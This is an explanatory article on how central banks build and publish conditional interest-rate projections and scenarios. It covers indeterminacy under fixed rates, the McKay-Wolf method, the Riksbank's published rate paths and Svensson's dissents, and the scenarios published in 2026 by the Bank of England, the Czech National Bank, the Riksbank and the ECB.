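The calculation above had a single answer because everything returned to normal in the fourth period. If the bank promises to keep the rate at its normal level forever, whatever happens to inflation, the same equations have infinitely many solutions. Under this rate path, inflation and output may stay normal, or both may start one point above normal, with the gap halving each period to 0.5, 0.25 and so on. If people expect the extra inflation, borrowing seems cheaper, so they spend more and create the inflation they expected.

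In 1975, Thomas Sargent and Neil Wallace showed that in their model, a central bank that fixed the interest rate without regard to prices left the price level undetermined. So there can be many self-consistent forecasts for one row of a table of projections, just as there could be for the single forecast of a bank run.

The usual remedy is for the bank to react to inflation, for example by raising the rate by 1.5 points for every extra point of inflation. In this model, any departure from the normal path would then lead to ever larger swings. Economists usually rule out such explosive paths, which leaves only the normal one. Staff can therefore study a fixed rate by holding it for a few years and assuming that the bank then returns to its rule.

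*Are central banks' projections meaningful?* (Galí, 2011) describes three ways to construct projections that avoid the problem of multiple solutions. All three produce the same interest-rate path but different projections for inflation and output, so it is unclear what a projection "for" that path means.

An original example based on the two equations shows how this can happen. The bank could promise to keep the rate normal as long as inflation is normal, and to move it by 1.5 points for every point by which inflation departs from normal. Or it could promise to keep the rate normal as long as inflation follows a path on which extra inflation starts at one point and halves each period, and to move the rate by 1.5 points for every point by which inflation departs from that path. If people believe the promise, inflation follows the path the bank named, and the rate stays normal in either case.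 The two promises differ in how the bank would have reacted to other inflation rates, which the published rate path doesn't show.

In such a model, a table that labels its rows only by interest rate is therefore incomplete. The bank would also have to state what it would do if inflation turned out differently and after the path ended. Few readers would look for this in a chart of interest rates.

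### Building a path from past surprises

McKay and Wolf's method combines estimates of how the economy reacted to past policy surprises, which requires fewer assumptions about how the economy works than solving a complete model. Some surprises change the interest rate immediately, while others are news that the bank will change it later. If the bank has data on enough different surprises, it can find a combination that would lead people to expect the whole path it wants to study.

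Suppose, for example, that researchers have estimated the effects of two surprises:

| Surprise today | Rate now | Expected rate next quarter | Inflation now |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank raises the rate | +1 | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| The bank announces a rise for next quarter | 0 | +1 | −0.3 |

To study a rate that is one point higher in both quarters, they add half of the second surprise to the first. The rate is one point higher now, people expect the same next quarter, and inflation falls by 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55 points. An older method, developed by Christopher Sims and Tao Zha, uses only the first kind of surprise, once now to raise the rate and again next quarter to keep it there. The rate path is the same, but people don't expect next quarter's surprise, so inflation falls by only 0.4 points now.

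The newer method assumes that effects are proportional, so a two-point rise does twice as much as a one-point rise, and a cut has the opposite effect of an equal rise. It also assumes that policy affects people only through the rates they expect, so it doesn't matter whether they expect a 4% rate because the bank has adopted a new rule or because it has announced an exception to the old one. McKay and Wolf show that many standard models meet this second assumption. Under both assumptions, the method avoids the Lucas critique, even though its estimates come from a time when the bank followed its old rule.

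The second assumption fails if people learn something about the economy from the bank's decision. In the earlier inflation example, suppose people think an announcement of 4% means the bank has seen worrying data, and this alone adds 0.3 points to inflation. The correct forecast is then 1.6% instead of 1%. McKay and Wolf say the main exception is models in which the bank and the public have different information. They also consider the method unsuitable for a change in the inflation target, which would alter the normal state of the economy rather than the bank's reaction to a disturbance.

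A later paper, *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024), makes the same point about a simpler statistical technique that estimates the effect of a surprise separately for each future date. It calls the agreement between its results and those of McKay and Wolf "a scope condition rather than a resolution of the Lucas critique". This means the estimates hold for a new policy if people care only about the expected rate, but they can't show whether that is true.

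In practice, researchers also have too few kinds of surprise. A path of 12 quarters can require 12 kinds, and McKay and Wolf had two, one that affected the rate briefly and one that affected it more gradually. They chose the combination that came closest to the desired policy. For a disturbance to investment, they could closely reproduce several policies, including one that stabilised output and one that followed a standard rule for inflation, but not a fixed interest rate, which is the policy behind the constant-rate baseline. If a fixed rate allows many solutions, the method finds only one, so the bank doesn't learn how many others there are.

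### Choosing a path when the effects are uncertain

Even if the method is right, its estimates are uncertain, which matters when the bank uses the table to choose a rate. Suppose the bank wants to lower inflation by one point, and its best estimate is that each extra point on the rate lowers inflation by one point, with a standard error of 0.5. If it treats the estimate as exact, it raises the rate by one point, and the expected squared error is 0.25. If it raises the rate by 0.8 points instead, inflation will fall by only 0.8 points on average, but the expected squared error drops to 0.20 because errors in the estimate have less effect when the rate change is smaller.

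*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (Kitagawa and Martinalli, 2026) extends this reasoning to whole rate paths. It compares paths that the bank enforces through a new surprise each quarter with paths that it announces at the start. In this framework, the bank still reacts to later events in its usual way after announcing a path, so the announcement is not a promise to hold the rate whatever happens.

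In simulations based on American data, they compared the usual practice of treating estimates as exact with a rule that allows for uncertainty. The rule did better for at least 95% of the parameter values they tried. The usual practice typically fell short of the best possible choice by almost eight times as much as the rule did when the bank relied on surprises, and by three times as much when it made an announcement.

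Using only data up to the end of 2005, they also worked out which path the Federal Reserve should have chosen at the start of 2006 to stabilise output and inflation over the next eight quarters. When the bank relied on surprises, both methods recommended a much higher rate than the actual one. But the bank would have needed large surprises for several quarters in a row, and people would probably have started to expect them.

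For an announced path, Kitagawa and Martinalli had estimates for only three kinds of policy surprise, too few to control the expected rate in all eight quarters. The rule that allows for uncertainty still recommended raising the rate and then partly lowering it. The path calculated by treating the estimates as exact changed shape and sign, so a bank using that method would have had to decide whether to announce its path before it knew whether to raise or lower the rate.

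## What central banks have published and how it was received

Most central banks that choose a rate path don't publish it. Central Banking's *Most key projection models capture policy rates* reports a 2026 survey in which 61.3% of central banks' economics departments included the policy rate in their main forecasting models. Three of those departments, or 15.8%, published the resulting rate forecast. These percentages imply that 19 of 31 departments included the rate, so fewer than one in ten of all those surveyed published a rate path.

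New Zealand began publishing a forecast path for interest rates in 1997, followed by Norway in 2005, Sweden and Iceland in 2007, and the Czech Republic in 2008, as Lars Svensson recounts in *Policy Expectations and Policy Evaluations* (2010). Norway's central bank assesses the outlook for its policy rate in four reports a year, including *Monetary Policy Report 2/2026* (2026). The Czech forecast includes a path for short-term market rates, which the bank's board need not follow. In the Czech National Bank's spring *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), the forecast was consistent with a rise in market rates in the second quarter, but the board discussed it and left the bank's own rates unchanged.

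Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, has tried all three of the usual baselines. At first its forecasts assumed a constant interest rate. It raised the rate if forecast inflation two years ahead was above the 2% target and lowered it if forecast inflation was below. A forecast that missed the target was therefore a reason to change the rate, which would make the forecast wrong. In 2005 the Riksbank switched to the path that investors expected, and in February 2007 it switched to its own forecast of the rate.

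Svensson, then a deputy governor of the Riksbank, argued that a bank that does not publish its expected interest-rate path hides the most important information, because the rate over the next few months has very little effect on inflation. Sceptics expected the bank's forecasts of its own rate to be badly wrong, and the Swedish record supports both their view and Svensson's.

### Voting on a path

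For a time, the Riksbank also published what would follow from paths it had not chosen for the repo rate, its policy rate. Its *Monetary Policy Report February 2009* (2009) had a section on an alternative scenario for the rate, and so did its *Monetary Policy Report* (2010). The 2010 charts compared the majority's path with a higher and a lower one.

Svensson voted for a lower path. According to the Riksbank's *Repo rate left unchanged at 0.25 per cent* (2010), he wanted to cut the rate to zero and keep the path 0.25 percentage points below the majority's until the end of the year. Svensson (2010), in *Why a lower repo rate path?*, a speech given that month, used the bank's own model to estimate the effects of lowering the path by that much for four quarters:

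| Effect of the lower path | If the bank announces it | If the bank surprises people |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation | Just over 0.4 points higher | Smaller increase |
| Output | Just over 0.4% higher | Smaller increase |
| Hours worked | About 0.35% higher | 0.23% higher |
| Jobs | Over 16,000 more | Just under 11,000 more |

The job figures assume that employment rises in step with hours worked.

The Riksbank's charts used the surprise method, even though the board was choosing an interest-rate path to announce. Svensson objected that a bank planning such a surprise would be misleading the public. The cut has about one and a half times as much effect on hours worked when it is announced as when it is a surprise, so the charts understated the effect of the board's choice.

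Svensson compared the paths by their mean squared gap. For inflation, this is the average of (forecast − 2)² over the forecast period, and there are similar measures for output and hours. The lower path had the smallest gap on all three. The majority's report nevertheless said that whether another path would be better "is not a simple question to answer", though Svensson thought the question was very simple.

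The majority stressed how uncertain the measures of spare capacity were, and Svensson replied that every available measure led to the same conclusion. He also argued that house prices and mortgages did not threaten financial stability and should not affect the decision. The charts could not settle that question because they showed neither house prices nor household debt. Publishing the alternatives did not end the dispute, but it let outsiders see what the majority had rejected. *The debate our Fed ought to be having*, a post on the economist's blog The Money Illusion, praised the Riksbank for explaining the alternatives so clearly.

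By October 2010, the contents page of the Riksbank's *Monetary Policy Report* (2010) no longer listed an alternative scenario for the repo rate. The board raised the rate to 1% that month and published a path rising to 3.4% by the end of 2013. Deputy governors Svensson and Karolina Ekholm preferred a rate of 0.75% and a path rising to 2.7%. The Riksbank's *Repo rate raised by 0.25 percentage points to 1.0 per cent* (2010) records that they also disputed the forecast attached to the majority's path, arguing that this path would mean tighter policy and a stronger currency than the report showed.

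### Whether investors followed the path

Svensson compared the Riksbank's interest rate path with the rates investors expected just before and just after each of 15 announcements between February 2007 and October 2009. The expected rates came from the prices of contracts that fix a rate in advance, after the bank's staff had adjusted those prices for risk. He considered the period too short for a proper statistical analysis, and he sat on the board whose work he was judging.

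Until early 2009, investors had usually anticipated the path or moved towards it after the announcement. In February 2009, for example, the Riksbank cut its rate from 2% to 1% and lowered the path by slightly more than a point, and investors had expected most of this. A year earlier, the Riksbank had surprised investors by raising the rate exactly as its path had shown, when they expected it to leave the rate unchanged and lower the path.

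That changed in April 2009, when the Riksbank cut the rate to 0.5% and published a path that kept it there through 2010. Investors expected much higher rates in 2010, and their expectations rose slightly after the announcement. When the Riksbank cut the rate to 0.25% in July, investors accepted the path for the rest of 2009 but not for 2010.

The gap does not seem to have come from greater optimism about the economy among money-market participants. In an October 2009 survey, they expected growth of 0.93% over the coming year, while the Riksbank forecast 2.57%. They also expected slightly lower inflation than the Riksbank did.

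Another of Svensson's explanations is that investors heard a promise the Riksbank had not meant to make. The bank repeatedly said that its path was a forecast and not a promise, so the rate could turn out higher or lower. But it also said that 0.25% was in practice as low as the rate could go. If the rate can only rise, uncertainty raises the average expected rate. For example, if there is a 70% chance that the rate stays at 0.25% and a 30% chance that it rises to 1.25%, the average is 0.55%, even though the most likely rate is 0.25%. Svensson doubted that this explained the whole gap, and he did not rule out that the expectations simply made little sense.

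The gap mattered because borrowing costs depend on the rates investors expect. The Riksbank's inflation forecast assumed that people expected its low rate path. They expected a higher one, so policy was tighter than the bank intended, and Svensson concluded that an accurate inflation forecast would have been lower. The Riksbank also offered banks fixed-rate loans of about a year, which Svensson thought could show that it took its path seriously.

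Three years later, investors expected lower rates than the Riksbank did. In the February minutes of the Riksbank (2012), Svensson complained that the bank's rate forecasts had lost contact with reality. Part of the argument was about foreign interest rates, which affected the Swedish path. One colleague replied that the bank's forecasts of foreign rates differed from market expectations only for the period after 2014, and that this did not matter for that day's decision. Another pointed out that market expectations could be very volatile. According to the April minutes of the Riksbank (2012), market prices implied an 80% probability of a cut. The path published that month kept the rate at 1.5% until early 2013.

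In both periods, the rate later departed from the path in the direction investors had expected. It rose sooner than the 2009 paths had shown and fell below the 2012 path. Two episodes do not prove that investors forecast better than the bank, and the bank may have changed course partly because investors did not believe its path. Market rates differed from the path, which shows that investors did not treat it as a promise they could rely on. Market rates do not show how households read the path, and someone with a mortgage may well take a published rate more literally than a bond trader does.

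### How accurate the paths were

The October 2009 path, as reported in Currency Thoughts' *Swedish Riksbank Monetary Policy Unchanged* (2009), showed a first rise no earlier than the last quarter of 2010 and a rate of 4% near the end of 2012. The Riksbank's *Repo rate unchanged at 1.50 per cent* (2012) gives the path from April 2012, and the Riksbank's *Repo rate unchanged at 1.50 per cent* (2012) from July gives a lower one. A post on the economics blog New Monetarism (2014) quotes the decision of April 2014 to hold the rate at 0.75%. Together with the October 2010 path, these give the following comparison:

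| Path | Forecast | Later rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2009 | 0.25% until at least the fourth quarter of 2010 | 0.55% on average in the third quarter of 2010 |
| October 2009 | 4% near the end of 2012 | 1.5% in July 2012 |
| October 2010 | 3.4% at the end of 2013 | 0.75% in April 2014 |
| October 2010, dissenters | 2.7% at the end of 2013 | 0.75% in April 2014 |
| April 2012 | 2.2% in early 2014 | 0.75% in April 2014 |

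The first forecast was slightly too low and the others were far too high. The dissenters came closer than the majority in 2010 but still missed by about two points. The errors are not independent, because they all come from the same few years. *Review of the Riksbank's Monetary Policy 2010-2015*, written for the Swedish parliament, describes policy in that period as having come "full circle" after starting from a rate close to zero.

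An incorrect forecast of the interest rate does not by itself show that the bank misjudged the effects of interest rates. The inflation forecast published in October 2010 assumed that the rate would rise to 3.4%. The rate never reached that level, so inflation under those conditions was never observed. One could check the forecast only by rerunning the model with the actual rates.

The Riksbank provided some indirect evidence in April 2014, when it noted that inflation had been weaker than expected for some time. Interest rates had been much lower than the bank had planned in 2010, which should have pushed inflation up. A forecast based on the actual rates would probably have been even further off, unless outside events account for the difference.

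The financial news service MNI (2024) observed that the Riksbank's low-inflation scenario had recently been closer to actual inflation than its main forecast. But when a bank publishes several scenarios, there is a good chance that one of them will look right afterwards, and readers can't know in advance which one.

### The Bank of England after the Bernanke review

Ben Bernanke's 2024 review recommended that the Bank of England publish the effects of alternative rate paths, but the Bank's new format at first put more emphasis on other uncertainties. Pepperstone's *November 2025 BoE Review* (2025), a broker's note, describes a central projection with a set of risks and scenarios. Economists who follow the Bank welcomed the attempt to convey uncertainty but criticised parts of the reform. Central Banking's *Forecasting* page summarised their reaction in the headline "Scenario analysis difficult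 to get right".

In April 2026 the Bank dropped the central projection altogether. Milliken (2026), reporting for Reuters, attributed the change to the uncertainty caused by the Iran war. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for that month had three scenarios instead. In A, energy prices fell back quickly and households cut their spending. In B, energy prices stayed higher for longer. In C, they rose sharply and stayed high, and workers and firms reacted with larger increases in wages and prices. The Bank forecast these inflation rates, in per cent:

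| Scenario | Mid-2026 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.1 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| B | 3.1 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| C | 3.6 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 2.6 |

All three use the same interest rates, which are taken from market prices before the meeting and peak at 4.2% in 2027. The table therefore shows how the war might affect inflation, but not how inflation would differ if the Bank set other rates.

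A separate section of the report did vary the rate. In the staff's model of scenario C, the rate rose to about 5.25% by early 2027. Inflation peaked lower and returned to target sooner, but output was lower and a recession was more likely. Readers could therefore compare two policies for scenario C, which is much closer to what Bernanke had recommended.

After the Bank of England's April meeting, investors expected slightly fewer rate increases. According to Peel Hunt's *Bank of England scenarios from the April Monetary Policy Report* (2026), a note from a London investment bank, the number they expected by the end of the year fell from three to 2.6. If each increase is a quarter of a point, this lowered the expected rate by about 0.1 points. The Bank's scenarios assumed that rates would follow the path investors expected, and the announcement had already changed that path slightly. Investors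 were also reacting to the vote and the Bank's other statements, so it is unclear how much of the change the scenarios caused.

The same note criticised the three scenarios as needlessly confusing and too focused on inflation, and called for one in which output fell sharply and inflation dropped well below target from 2028. The criticism of the selection seems fair. As with the climate scenarios, readers may take the middle scenario for the most likely, so adding one at either end can change their impression even if the Bank's view has not changed.

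None of the three scenarios came true as a whole. Inflation was 2.6% in June, below the April projections. Oil had fallen to about $78 a barrel by mid-July, but averaged $108 in the weeks before the November report. By then, the Bank expected inflation of around 5% in mid-2027, much closer to C than to A or B. The range in the April table therefore included the later forecast, although oil had not followed any of the three assumed paths. Scenarios are often hard to check because each one combines several assumptions, and usually only some turn out to be right.

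The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for July brought back a central projection, with a milder and an adverse scenario beside it. It projected inflation of 2.1% at the end of 2027. By November the projection had risen to 4.0%, mainly because energy prices had gone up again, and the Bank raised its rate from 3.75% to 4%.

### Three outlooks and three policies

Bernanke's recommendation is easiest to recognise in the Bank of England's November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), which has a section on the forecasts "under alternative monetary policy stances". The section shows inflation and output under three interest rate paths for each of three projections: a central one, an adverse one with higher energy prices, and one with weaker demand. The first path comes from market prices, and the second from a simple formula that sets the rate according to spare capacity and inflation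 excluding energy. The third comes from a model that calculates the best compromise between stable inflation, stable output and small changes in the rate.

If the Bank's interest rate followed the market path, which reaches 4.9% at the end of 2027, inflation at the end of 2029 would be 1.8% in the central projection, 2.2% in the adverse scenario and 1.2% with weaker demand. The model's optimal interest rate is on average 0.7 points higher in the adverse scenario than in the central projection, and 0.5 points lower with weaker demand. Under the simple formula, the rate is only 0.3 points higher and 0.2 points lower, respectively. If the Bank followed the formula, inflation would not return to 2% within the forecast period in either the central projection or the adverse scenario.

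The weaker-demand scenario also includes some of what the critic of the April report had asked for, though growth in that scenario slows to 0.3% in 2027 instead of turning negative.

The July report warned readers not to treat the policy paths as alternative paths for the Bank's own rate. Market rates include risk premia, the extra return that investors demand for uncertainty, so a market path of 4.9% does not mean that investors expect the Bank to set its rate at 4.9%. The November report adds that inflation within the forecast period can depend on policy after the period ends. Two paths that look identical on the chart could therefore lead to different inflation, as in the textbook model, where the bank's later reactions determined the outcome.

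The Bank also said that its decisions do not follow mechanically from the formulas. This protects it from being accused of breaking a promise, but readers have to guess which of the three policies it is closest to following.

### Scenarios in Prague, Stockholm and Frankfurt

Other central banks published scenarios for the same war, but treated the interest rate differently:

| Publication | What varies | Interest rate |
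|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, April 2026 scenarios | Energy prices, spending, wages and prices | The same in all three |
| Bank of England, November 2026 policy stances | The rate path, within each of three outlooks | Three paths |
| Czech National Bank scenarios | Energy prices or a downturn | Reacts to the event |
| Riksbank, March 2026 scenarios | Effects of the war | Reacts to the event |
| ECB, June 2026 scenarios | Energy prices, uncertainty, wages and prices | No alternative paths |

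Only the November stances show what difference the bank's own choice would make. The others are conditional on an outside event, even where the forecast includes a new interest rate.

The Czech scenarios are the clearest about that rate. Newsquawk's *CNB announces that new forecasts include alternative scenarios* reports that higher energy prices would imply a Prague interbank rate of around 4.5% by the end of the year, while lower prices would imply a small decline. A downturn would take the rate below 3% in 2027. A borrower can use these figures to prepare for each case, but they do not show how high inflation would be if energy prices rose and the bank left its rate unchanged.

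The Riksbank came somewhat closer to answering that question. Its *Monetary Policy Report March 2026* (2026) called the main scenario "highly uncertain", and the bank left the policy rate at 1.75%. MNI's *Riksbank Review* (2026) quotes the scenario with higher inflation, in which the bank starts raising the rate in the summer and lowers it again once inflation falls. The Riksbank also considered delaying the increases, but warned that this might require sharper ones later, at a greater cost to households and companies. It therefore compared two policies for the same event, as in Svensson's day.

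Professional readers seem to understand that such rates are conditional. MNI's *Riksbank Review* (2025) told clients to treat the bank's scenarios as illustrations of the risks on the board's mind and how it might respond to them, not as guidance. MNI felt it had to explain this, which suggests that some readers might have taken them as guidance.

The ECB described its June scenarios as illustrations rather than forecasts and assigned them no probabilities. Its staff projected inflation for 2027 of 2.3% in the baseline, 1.8% in the milder scenario, 3.0% in the adverse one and 5.3% in the severe one. In the same report, they tested the effects of different energy prices and exchange rates, but not of different interest rates.

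The ECB raised its rates by a quarter of a point that month. Its *Economic Bulletin Issue 4, 2026* (2026) called the decision "robust across a range of scenarios". That is plausible for the adverse and severe scenarios, in which inflation stays above the 2% target through 2028, but less obvious for the milder one, in which inflation falls to 1.8% in 2027 and stays there in 2028. A reader would need to see each scenario with and without the increase to check the claim, but the ECB published only one version of each.
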